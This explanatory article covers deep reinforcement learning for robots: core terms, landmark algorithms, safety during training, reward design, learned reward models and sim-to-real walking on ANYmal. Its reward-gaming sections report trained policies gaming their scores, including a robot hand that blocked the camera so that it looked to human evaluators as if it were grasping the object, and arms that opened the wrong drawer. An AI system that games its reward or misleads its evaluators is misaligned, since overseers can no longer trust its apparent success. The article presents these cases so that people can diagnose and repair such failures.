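# Deep reinforcement learning for robots: how policies are trained, where they are deployed and how safety is handled

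## Deep reinforcement learning and the claim that it neglected safety

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control something by trial and error. The network chooses actions, the results receive a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to choose high-scoring actions more often. Researchers have used it to play video games, make simulated bodies walk, and control drones, legged robots and robot arms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method's most notable milestones came in games and simulation because a network can gather extensive experience there. On a physical robot, trial and error is often slow, unsafe or both.

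Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) that most work combining deep networks with reinforcement learning pursued harder tasks or faster learning and did not explicitly consider uncertainty or safety during training. They made this claim in one sentence, and its meaning depends on a few technical terms.

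### The basic terms, on one robot

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, trained a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to screw a cap onto a bottle. The robot's *state* is the full physical situation at one instant: the joint angles, the hand's pose, the bottle's position, and how fast each is changing. In this work's tasks, the state consisted of 14 to 32 numbers. A robot rarely has access to all of them, since no sensor directly measures the bottle's position. It instead receives an *observation*, here a colour camera image, joint readings and the hand's pose, about 200,000 numbers in total. An *action* is what the robot does for the next fraction of a second, here seven torques for the arm's motors. Physics then determines the next state, but the training algorithm starts without a model of that physics.

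The *reward* is a number that the robot receives at every step. For the bottle cap, it rose as three points on the hand came nearer to their targets, as the motors used less torque, and as the wrist spun. (Levine and colleagues write it as a cost to minimise, which is the reward with its sign flipped.) Training takes nothing else about the task into account, so if the designers don't include a penalty for cracking the bottle, training does not penalise it.

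Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the trial, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

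The *policy* is the function that turns what the robot senses into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Training searches for the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is an average over many runs, so a policy can rank highest despite rare accidents. Suppose a fast policy scores 100 points on 99 runs and −500 on the hundredth, when it wrecks the arm. Its average is 94, so training would favor it over a slow policy that scores 90 every time and never breaks anything.

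A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a state, or from a state and an action together. The second kind, usually written $Q$, obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a') \,\right]$$

The value of doing $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action $a'$ that the policy $\pi$ takes in the next state $s'$. An algorithm can therefore learn from single steps, by moving its estimate before a step towards the reward plus its discounted estimate after the step.

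Algorithms differ in which data they can use. An *on-policy* method learns only from trials run with the current policy, so it needs new trials after each update. An *off-policy* method can also reuse older data or data from another controller. This matters on a robot because every trial takes time and wears the hardware. Tang and colleagues nevertheless found that on-policy methods dominate the more mature applications, mostly with training in simulation, because off-policy methods tend to be less stable.

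Algorithms also differ in whether they learn a *model of the dynamics*, which predicts the next state from the present state and action. A model-free method learns which actions lead to reward without building such a model. A model-based method can predict the likely result of an action before performing it, and generally needs fewer trials. Levine and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to each moment of a movement, which let the PR2 learn to stack Lego blocks or thread a ring onto a peg in about 20 to 25 trials per task.

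### What the neural network adds

None of the above requires a neural network. A table could store a value for every state and action, but it would not generalise, because what is learned from one camera image would not carry over to an almost identical one. Before 2013, most successful systems that worked from images or sound therefore applied a simple linear function to hand-designed features, and the quality of those features limited their performance.

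A deep network learns the features and the control together. It can also produce continuous actions, which a table of options handles badly. Lillicrap and colleagues give the example of an arm with seven joints. Even if each motor can only push one way, push the other way or do nothing, the arm has $3^7 = 2187$ possible actions at every step, and delicate work needs many more settings per motor.

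Using large neural networks makes reinforcement learning less reliable. The mathematical guarantees that a method will converge no longer apply, and in practice training can diverge. Two features of reinforcement learning make this worse. Successive observations are very similar, whereas most methods for training networks assume independent samples. The data also change as the policy changes. If a robot's policy starts to favour moving left, its new data will soon come mostly from the left side of the room.

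### Games, simulated bodies and a real arm

Deep reinforcement learning took off after a result on Atari 2600 games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network, the Deep Q-Network or DQN, to estimate the value of each joystick action from the last four screen images. The reward was the change in score. To keep training stable, they stored the last million steps in a *replay memory* and trained on random samples from it, which reduces the correlation between neighbouring steps and makes the method off-policy. Using the same architecture and training settings for all seven games, the network beat earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three. It scored 168 in Breakout against the expert's 31, but only 1,705 in Seaquest, a submarine game, against the expert's 28,010. Later systems did better on many of the games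 where DQN had fallen short, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a retrospective on reinforcement learning in games, reports success across 57 Atari games by 2020.

Joystick games have between 4 and 18 possible actions. Simulated bodies need continuous torques, and two methods from 2015 supplied them. The first was trust region policy optimisation, or TRPO, by Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. It collects trials with the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and then looks for new network weights $\theta$ that solve

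$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] \le \delta$$

The left-hand side makes actions with high estimated value more probable. The constraint keeps the new policy close to the old one, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ and $\delta$ was 0.01. With this method, a simulated swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker learned to move forward from simple rewards for speed. An older method without the hard constraint never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. The "trust region" limits how much the policy changes in one update but not what the body does, so it is not a safety feature, although the name sounds like one.

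Lillicrap and colleagues developed an off-policy algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG. One network, the actor, outputs the torques. A second, the critic, estimates $Q$, and training adjusts the actor toward actions with higher estimated $Q$. The algorithm adds random noise to every action during training to discover new behaviour. DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks, nearly all within 2.5 million steps, and on some of them it outscored a planner that had full access to the simulator's physics. Results varied between runs. In a car-racing game, some copies of the network learned to complete a lap while others, with the same settings, learned nothing sensible.

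Levine and colleagues worked on the physical PR2, where running millions of steps was not feasible. In their method, guided policy search, simple controllers, one for each starting position, first learn the movement by trial and error, given the exact positions of the objects. A network with 92,000 parameters then learns to reproduce those movements from the camera image. Each task took between 156 and 288 five-second trials, which made up about 15 minutes of the three to four hours of total training time. On the positions used in training, the network hung up a coat hanger in every attempt, put a block into a shape-sorting cube in 96 per cent, fitted a toy hammer under a nail in 91 per cent and screwed on a bottle cap in 89 per cent. With clutter in view, success on the bottle cap fell to 62.5 per cent. A more conventional design, in which a separate vision system first located the target,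 never got the block into the cube.

### Why failure is cheap in a game

DQN starts by choosing all its actions at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random actions falls to one in ten, where it stays for the rest of training. Training lasted 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The program loses a huge number of lives in that time, but each loss only forfeits the points it would have gone on to win, and the next game starts afresh.

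Simulated bodies have the same protection. Schulman and colleagues ended the episode and began a new one when their hopper fell over, which they detected from the height and angle of its torso. Lillicrap and colleagues also gave falls a negative reward, and in the racing game a collision deducted one point. One variant of TRPO returns the system to an earlier state to try several different actions from it, which Schulman and colleagues note is typically possible only in simulation.

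Training a physical robot also requires treating some failures as worse than others. Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to +1, 0 or −1 so that the same settings would work across games with very different scores, and noted that the network could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. This hardly matters in Pong, but the same scheme on a car would penalize a scrape as heavily as a crash that destroys the vehicle.

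The underlying difficulty, as Kahn and colleagues describe it, is that a robot can learn the outcome of an action only by carrying it out, so it must experience some collisions to learn to avoid them. A prior model, a simulator or a human demonstration can reduce the need for collisions, but each relies on knowledge from elsewhere that may be wrong about the robot's actual surroundings.

### What the 2017 remark covers

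In the related-work section of their paper, Kahn and colleagues list four applications that combine deep networks with reinforcement learning. These are the four works above: DQN for video games, TRPO and DDPG for simulated robots, and guided policy search for manipulation. They then write that most such applications "focus on task complexity or learning speed" and do not explicitly consider uncertainty and safety during training.

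The remark fairly describes those four works. DQN does not represent damage, and in TRPO and DDPG a fall means only a lower score or an early restart. But three of the four used no physical robot, so it would be odd to fault them for not protecting one. In the fourth, only the simple controllers ran on the PR2 during training, which Levine and colleagues say avoids running half-trained networks on physical hardware. This precaution removes one hazard but sets no limit on harm, so the remark is accurate here only because of the word "explicitly". The remark also generalises from four examples rather than surveying the literature, and it appears in a passage meant to set the paper's own contribution apart.

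In the same section, Kahn and colleagues acknowledge much earlier work on safe control of autonomous cars, legged robots and quadrotors, so they are not accusing robotics in general. They credit reachability methods, which compute the states a system could get into, with appealing theoretical guarantees, but object that these methods cannot handle rich sensor input such as camera images and are often hard to scale up. They also mention learned failure predictors that hand control to a safe controller designed by people, and model-based learning methods that already accounted for uncertainty. They name an exception within deep learning from the same Berkeley group, PLATO, which kept training safe by using a planner with access to the true state of the world. The gap they describe is therefore limited to deep networks that learn from raw sensor data by trial and error, with no privileged knowledge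 of their surroundings. This part of the field grew fastest afterwards.

### Three questions that the word "safety" runs together

Whether a robot does harm *while it learns* depends on every policy it tries during training, not only the final one. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, written at Berkeley, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) explain why an ordinary penalty doesn't prevent this harm. If the designers subtract points for unsafe states and raise the penalty over time, the policy should respect the limit once training has converged. But it may break the limit any number of times before then, and on a robot those violations happen in the physical world. Progress has been slow. Seven years later, Tang and colleagues found that most areas of robotics still lacked mechanisms for safe exploration (trying new actions without exceeding a stated limit on harm), with human supervision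 as the only current alternative.

Harm done by the finished policy is a separate matter from harm done during training, and a method can be safe at one stage but not the other. A policy trained wholly in simulation hurts nobody during training, but it may still fail in a real building because the simulator modelled friction incorrectly. Held and colleagues make the same point about robots that learn in an isolated room, which protects bystanders during training but gives the robot no experience around people it could injure. Conversely, a small car that bumps into every wall of its test track during training may end up driving very well. The 2017 remark is only about training, although Kahn and colleagues wanted their own method to be safe at both stages.

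A robot also needs an estimate of its *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data and that more experience would reduce. With this estimate, it can slow down, stop or ask for help before a collision, instead of entering an unfamiliar corridor at the same speed as a familiar one. A network produces an output for any input, including a scene unlike anything in its training data, and the output may not indicate that the scene is unfamiliar. Even a policy that gives probabilities for actions may not spread them more widely in strange surroundings. The PR2 policy could not, because Levine and colleagues used the same spread for every observation. Adding a network that predicts danger does not solve the problem, because that network is just as unreliable in unfamiliar places. Kahn and colleagues warn that it may wrongly classify an unsafe environment as safe.

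## Choosing what the robot senses, controls and is rewarded for

Before training begins, designers choose what the network receives as input, what its output controls and what reward the training algorithm maximises. They usually make these choices with the task in mind, but the choices also affect safety. A well-chosen set of actions can rule out a dangerous movement that a reward could only discourage.

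### What the network receives

The simplest observations are the robot's own joint angles, joint speeds and body tilt. A legged robot can walk using only these, but it cannot detect a person in its path. Designers can add an estimated state, such as an object's position computed by a separate vision program. This keeps the input small but makes the policy depend on the estimate. The conventional design that failed at the PR2's shape-sorting task had the same dependence. Using camera images directly removes it, but the network must learn to ignore changes in lighting and background.

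The reward also depends on measurements. A simulator can compute it from the exact position of every object, even if the policy receives only images. On a physical robot, the reward has to come from sensors or from a person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no obvious reward formula.

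### What the policy controls

The PR2's network set motor torques directly. In many other robots, the policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple feedback controller turns the target into a torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

The first term works like a spring that pulls the joint from its current angle $q$ towards the target. The second works like a damper that resists the joint's speed $\dot q$.

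Limits are easy to add in this controller. Suppose $k_p$ is 40 newton-metres per radian and the policy outputs a target half a radian away. The spring term is 20 newton-metres, but if the controller caps torque at 10, the motor receives only 10, even if the target is farther away. The controller can also cap how far the target moves per step. At 0.02 radians per step and 50 steps a second, the target moves no faster than one radian a second. Both caps work from the first random action of training, before a penalty could have affected the policy.

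Under a torque cap, the maximum force a robot can apply still depends on how far from the joint it makes contact. Ten newton-metres at a joint produces 20 newtons half a metre away, but 100 newtons at ten centimetres. A tight cap can also cause accidents, since a legged robot may need a burst of torque to catch itself when it stumbles.

For robot arms, designers often use hand positions as actions. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Each action specifies either the hand's pose or the joint angles, and whether the gripper is open or closed. The network outputs several actions at a time.

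The learned policy can also steer another controller instead of commanding the robot directly. A *diffusion policy* produces a short sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to choose the noise fed into a diffusion policy that had been trained on demonstrations. The arm can then make only movements that the original network could already produce. This prevents most of the flailing of a randomly initialised policy, but the arm can still move towards the wrong object.

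### Sparse and dense rewards

With a *sparse* reward, the robot scores only when it completes the task. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, a person gave a physical WidowX arm +1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. Success rose from 5 to 75 per cent at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10 to 90 per cent at opening a drawer, measured over 20 trials each. This worked because the starting policy already succeeded occasionally. If an arm starts with random movements and never opens the drawer, every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

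A *dense* reward gives the robot credit for partial progress as well as for completing the task. *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023) compared dense and sparse rewards on a two-legged walker. Training with dense terms came close to the best achievable reward after about 200,000 training steps, while training with the sparse reward took longer. A combination of two dense terms, one of which rewarded forward speed, produced the longest walks.

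Dense rewards are easier to exploit. If a robot earns a point for each centimetre its hand moves towards a cup and loses nothing for moving away, rocking back and forth earns unlimited points. One remedy is to define a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that is higher in states closer to the goal, and to add $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over a whole trial the additions cancel in sequence:

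$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If designers set the potential to zero at the end of every trial, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the robot started, so the additions speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Most hand-written rewards lack this guarantee.

### A hand-written reward, term by term

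A typical reward for a walking robot looks like this:

$$r = w_1\, e^{-|v - v^{*}|^2/\sigma} - w_2\,|\tau|^2 - w_3\,|\tau \cdot \dot q| - w_4\,|a_t - a_{t-1}|^2 - w_5\,[\text{fall}]$$

The first term rewards matching the commanded speed $v^{*}$. The others deduct points for large torques, energy use, abrupt changes between consecutive actions, and falling. The torque and smoothness terms reduce strain on motors and gears, and the fall term covers the most obvious accident, so these three serve as proxies for safety. They protect the robot but don't account for bystanders. Because the terms are added together, a large enough speed reward can outweigh the deductions for rough motion, so the deductions discourage damage but set no limit on it.

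Christiano and colleagues wanted a policy to learn simulated tasks only from people. The usual early restart after a fall would have revealed information about the task, so they replaced it with an explicit penalty.

The weights can matter as much as the terms. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the full reward that its staff wrote to make a simulated one-legged hopper do a backflip:

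$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,P + 0.05\,u)$$

Here $\omega$ is the torso's backward rotation speed, $h$ its height and $u$ its backward travel speed. $P$ is the sum over all joints of action times joint speed, which is roughly the mechanical power of the motors. Because $\omega$ multiplies everything else, height adds nothing to the reward unless the body is also rotating backwards. The power term has the opposite sign from the one in a walking reward, so it rewards violent effort. The formula has no term for landing softly, which is harmless in simulation, but a hard landing could break a real robot's leg. The formula took two hours to write, and the resulting backflip was less elegant than one trained from human judgments in under an hour.

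### How a policy games its reward

A policy games its reward when it scores well without doing what the designers wanted. This requires no intent to cheat, because training reinforces any behavior that scores well.

Human judgment doesn't remove the problem. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of one to two seconds each and picks the better one. A network $\hat r$ learns a reward that explains these choices, on the assumption that

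$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}}$$

The policy trains on $\hat r$ while people continue to compare new clips. About 900 comparisons were enough for the backflip. But OpenAI also reported that a robot hand meant to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to evaluators to be holding the object. Training had rewarded the policy for producing images that people approved of. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

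Another failure came from a learned reward. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The reward network had learned only part of the task, and it received no new comparisons to correct it as the policy's behaviour changed.

### Rewards written by language models

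From 2023, researchers began using language models to write some reward code. The Eureka system gave a language model the simulator's code and a description of the task, and the model wrote several candidate reward programs. Eureka trained a policy with each and returned the results to the model for another round. This became practical because simulated training is now fast. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues took under four minutes to train a policy for a four-legged robot walking on flat ground.

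DrEureka, a 2024 successor aimed at physical robots, added a safety instruction to the prompt. The result is still a reward program, so safety is still handled through scoring. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that most methods of this kind need state information that is often unavailable outside a simulator.

### Rewards given by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text, so it can score a video of the robot against the written instruction. Lee and colleagues trained one with eight billion parameters to grade an attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it did not fulfil, or by cutting the video off early. Without these examples, a smaller version's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

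The larger model had an average error of 0.665 points on 2,831 attempts that people had checked, the lowest of 22 models, but its error rose to 1.394 on one two-armed robot. On the physical WidowX arm, policies trained with its scores had success rates of 50 per cent on the monkey task and 80 per cent on the drawer task, compared with 75 and 90 per cent for those trained with human rewards. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics, had an average error of 0.906 points, and policies trained with its scores succeeded only 10 and 45 per cent of the time. Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

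The grading rubric covers only the final state. An arm that knocks over a cup on its way to the drawer can still score a 5 if the instruction doesn't mention the cup.

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes three separately trained models: one compares two moments, one estimates progress from 0 to 1, and one decides whether the task is complete. The progress labels are based on elapsed time, so a frame 30 per cent of the way through a successful video is labelled 0.3 even if the robot was standing still. The progress model matched these labels exactly 13.87 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for random guessing among the eleven possible values. It came within 0.2 of the label in 50.58 per cent of cases. The completion model was right 69.38 per cent of the time, almost no better than before its specialised training.

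Such rough scores can still help. In simulation, the progress reward raised success from 55.6 to 58.9 per cent, compared with 60.7 for the simulator's exact reward. The gain is small given that results varied by two to three points between evaluations and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward. The RoboReward model, used in the same way, lowered success to 53.4 per cent despite its good benchmark score.

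For physical robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress scores to choose which of 60 recorded attempts per task a policy should imitate. Successes at opening a drawer rose from 28 to 37 in 60 trials. They fell to 11 when the original model, without the special training, chose the attempts.

Other work found worse failures. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward model repeatedly predicted success too early on a nut-assembly task, so the predicted reward rose throughout training even though the policy never completed the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that rewording the instruction can change the score of an identical attempt.

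One way to avoid these errors is to do without a reward model. Liu and colleagues instead compute the reward from how closely the proposed actions match a recorded demonstration. The policy then has no learned reward to exploit, but the reward doesn't measure what the actions would do to the world.

### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent case of reward gaming to appear on a physical robot. The researchers trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from the Robometer reward model, and then ran them on a Franka arm. Success rose, but so did the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Policies trained on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete improved without opening the wrong drawer more often.

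| Reward used in training | Correct drawer (%) | Wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's record | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer, repaired | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Each row covers 120 trials. The Robometer policies and those trained on the simulator's record differ by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, but the size of this gap is uncertain (95 per cent interval about 4 to 25). The simulated results, which cover many more trials, show the same pattern.

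An engineer could easily miss this, because the success rate was rising and the reward model looked accurate. Given one success and one failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved little. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

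The mathematics explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose training maximises reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then gives each possible attempt $\tau$ a probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. In the simulated drawer task, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings.

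Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs no training. They run the starting policy, label the outcomes and compare the average reward for each outcome. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. Restricting the actions did not prevent the problem. Wrong-object failures still increased in 11 of 20 training runs in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen network, or had a similarly restricted choice in a stacking task.

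Their repair returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position in the simulator, re-renders the images and scores those instead. An attempt that moves the wrong drawer then gets no reward for moving it. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring drawers. The repair needs a simulator that can reset the objects, so it cannot be used directly when a robot trains on real hardware. The check can still be used there if a person watches and labels the starting policy's attempts, which numbered between 120 and 512 in these studies.

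## Training in simulation and moving the policy to a real robot

Engineers usually train walking policies for four-legged robots by trial and error on virtual copies of the robot, then load the finished network onto the real machine and run it without further training. This process is called *sim-to-real transfer*. Tang and colleagues rate four-legged walking as one of the areas where deep reinforcement learning has delivered mature real-world solutions, and several manufacturers have built it into their products.

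The best worked example is ANYmal, a four-legged robot at ETH Zurich that weighs about 32 kilograms and has three motors in each leg. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained it to run and to get up after a fall (*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, 2019). Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues then had it walk outdoors without using cameras (*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, 2020). Rudin and colleagues cut the training time to minutes, and Miki and colleagues combined a blind walking controller with terrain perception (*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, 2022).

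| Work | New element | Training time | Result on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019 | Learned model of the motors | 4 hours (walking), 11 hours (getting up) | 1.5 m/s, a quarter above the robot's previous record |
| Lee and colleagues, 2020 | Teacher and student networks | 16 hours | Four 60-minute competition missions without a failure |
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | Thousands of robots on one graphics card | Under 20 minutes | Stairs and obstacles, with commands capped at 0.6 m/s |
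| Miki and colleagues, 2022 | Perception added to a blind controller | 120 hours | A 2.2 km mountain hike without a fall |

The training times are not directly comparable because the tasks and computers differed, and because Rudin and colleagues (who also supply the 120-hour figure) wanted the fastest training that still produced a usable robot, not the most robust policy.

### One round of training

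Rudin and colleagues put 4,096 copies of ANYmal on one virtual landscape and controlled them all with the same network. Fifty times a second, the network received each copy's body speed and tilt, joint angles and speeds, previous action and 108 ground heights measured around it. The network returned a target angle for every joint. After 24 steps, about half a second, the training algorithm updated the network from the resulting 98,304 samples. The copies then continued from where they were, using the updated network.

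Training took 1,500 of these rounds. Each copy therefore walked for only 12 minutes, but the copies together gathered 34 days of experience in under 20 minutes of real time.

Much of the speed comes from keeping all the computation on the graphics card, as Rudin and colleagues did. Earlier set-ups ran the physics on the main processor and the network on the graphics card, and moving data between the two can take up to 50 times as long as the card's own computation.

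If the number of samples per round stays fixed, adding copies of the robot shortens the stretch of movement each one contributes. Below about 25 steps per copy, the algorithm performed poorly because it needs rewards from several consecutive steps to evaluate an action. Having too few copies also hurt training, since one robot's consecutive samples are nearly identical. The best compromise for this task was 2,048 to 4,096 copies.

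Each simulated copy of the robot restarted when its body hit the ground, and also after 20 seconds so that it would meet new terrain. The value function can learn to predict a fall, but it can't predict the time limit because the observations contain no clock. So when time ran out, Rudin and colleagues added the value function's estimate of future reward, as though the walk had continued. Popular software packages left this step out, but including it raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

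### Proximal policy optimisation

The update in each round uses proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed as a simpler alternative to TRPO. (The 2019 and 2020 ANYmal papers still used TRPO.)

PPO needs two quantities for every recorded action. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the value function had predicted, so it is negative for a disappointing action. The ratio $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$ compares how probable the action is under the updated network with how probable it was when the robot took it. Training then maximises

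$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

Suppose the old policy chose a long stride with probability 10 per cent, and the stride worked better than expected. Training makes it more probable, but above 12 per cent the objective stops rising, so this sample gives no reason to go further. If the stride had worked badly, the incentive to avoid it would end at 8 per cent. The minimum covers the case where the network has drifted the wrong way. If the good stride has fallen to 5 per cent, the objective uses the true ratio of 0.5 instead of the clipped 0.8, and training still pulls the probability back up. (Joint angles are continuous, so in practice these are probability densities,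 but the arithmetic is the same.)

The clip matters because PPO makes several passes over each batch of data, which can ruin the policy if nothing limits how much it changes. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With the clip set at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the average score was 0.82. Without any limit it was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random. Replacing the clip with a penalty on changes to the policy gave 0.74 at best.

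PPO is on-policy, but its need for fresh data hardly matters in a simulator that produces a month of walking in 20 minutes.

### Harder terrain as the policy improves

If training starts on steep stairs, the robot falls immediately and the policy learns little. Designers therefore use a *curriculum*, which begins with easy conditions and makes them harder as training proceeds.

The version by Rudin and colleagues has levels, like a video game. Each copy starts in the middle of an eight-metre square of slopes, stairs, rough ground or scattered blocks. A copy that walks off the edge moves up a level, and one that covers less than half the distance its commanded speed required moves down. Steps grow from 5 to 20 centimetres and slopes from flat to 25 degrees. Copies that finish the top level go back to a random one, so the policy keeps training on easier ground too.

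Lee and colleagues measured how often the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 metres per second on each candidate terrain. They kept generating terrain on which this happened between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. A policy trained on uniformly random terrain succeeded significantly less often on the test slopes and steps.

Hwangbo and colleagues varied the reward instead of the ground. If the penalties for torque and joint speed are at full strength from the start, standing still scores well and the robot never learns to walk. They multiplied those penalties by a factor $k$ that started at 0.3 and rose towards 1 by the rule

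$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}$$

After 1,000 updates $k$ is about 0.94. The robot learns to move first and to move gently later. This order makes sense only in a simulator, because on a physical robot the penalties for rough motion would be weakest when the policy is least competent.

### Domain randomisation

No simulator matches the robot exactly. Design drawings leave out cables and electronics, for instance, and Hwangbo and colleagues expected their figures for ANYmal's mass distribution to be wrong by up to about 20 per cent. They therefore trained on 30 slightly different simulated models of ANYmal, varying the mass of each part by up to 15 per cent and shifting joints and centres of mass by up to two centimetres.

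This is *domain randomisation*. If $\xi$ stands for one setting of the simulator (its masses, friction, sensor noise and so on) and designers draw settings from a distribution $p(\xi)$, training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \pi, \xi\right]\,\right]$$

Researchers train the policy under a range of simulated conditions, hoping that at least one will match the real robot's behaviour closely enough. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot its own friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the body sideways or forwards every ten seconds.

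Because the formula is an average, a policy can still do badly at a rare combination, such as a heavy robot on a slippery slope. Designers can also only randomise what they thought to include. Widening the range tends to make a policy cautious on every variant, because it must cope with all of them.

### A learned model of the motors

Randomisation was not enough for ANYmal's motors. Each motor drives its joint through a spring, and each command passes through several layers of software and electronics that add their own delays before the motor produces a torque. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore recorded the real robot for less than four minutes while it stepped in place and someone pushed it. Sampling its 12 identical joints 400 times a second gave more than a million examples. They trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its three most recent position errors and speeds,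 and put it inside the simulator.

On data held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumes a perfect, instantaneous motor. On movements produced by the finished policies, the network's error was 0.97 newton-metres and the other model's was 5.74.

Hwangbo and colleagues also trained one policy with the perfect-motor assumption and another with a hand-built motor model tuned for more than a week. Neither could take a single step on the real ANYmal without falling, and the legs shook violently. The problem had not appeared in simulation because each policy was walking there with the same simulated motors it had trained on.

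### A teacher that knows the ground

A robot without cameras cannot sense how high the next step is or how slippery the ground is. When Lee and colleagues trained a walking policy for rough terrain using only the robot's own sensors, it failed to learn even to balance. They solved this by splitting the training into two parts.

A *teacher* network first learned in simulation by reinforcement learning. The simulator gave it the ground height at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside push. It learned quickly with this information, but it couldn't run on the real robot, which can't measure most of it.

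A *student* network then learned to copy the teacher from the body's own sensors and a two-second history of their readings. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\|\bar a_t - a_t\right\|^2 + \left\|\bar l_t - l_t\right\|^2$$

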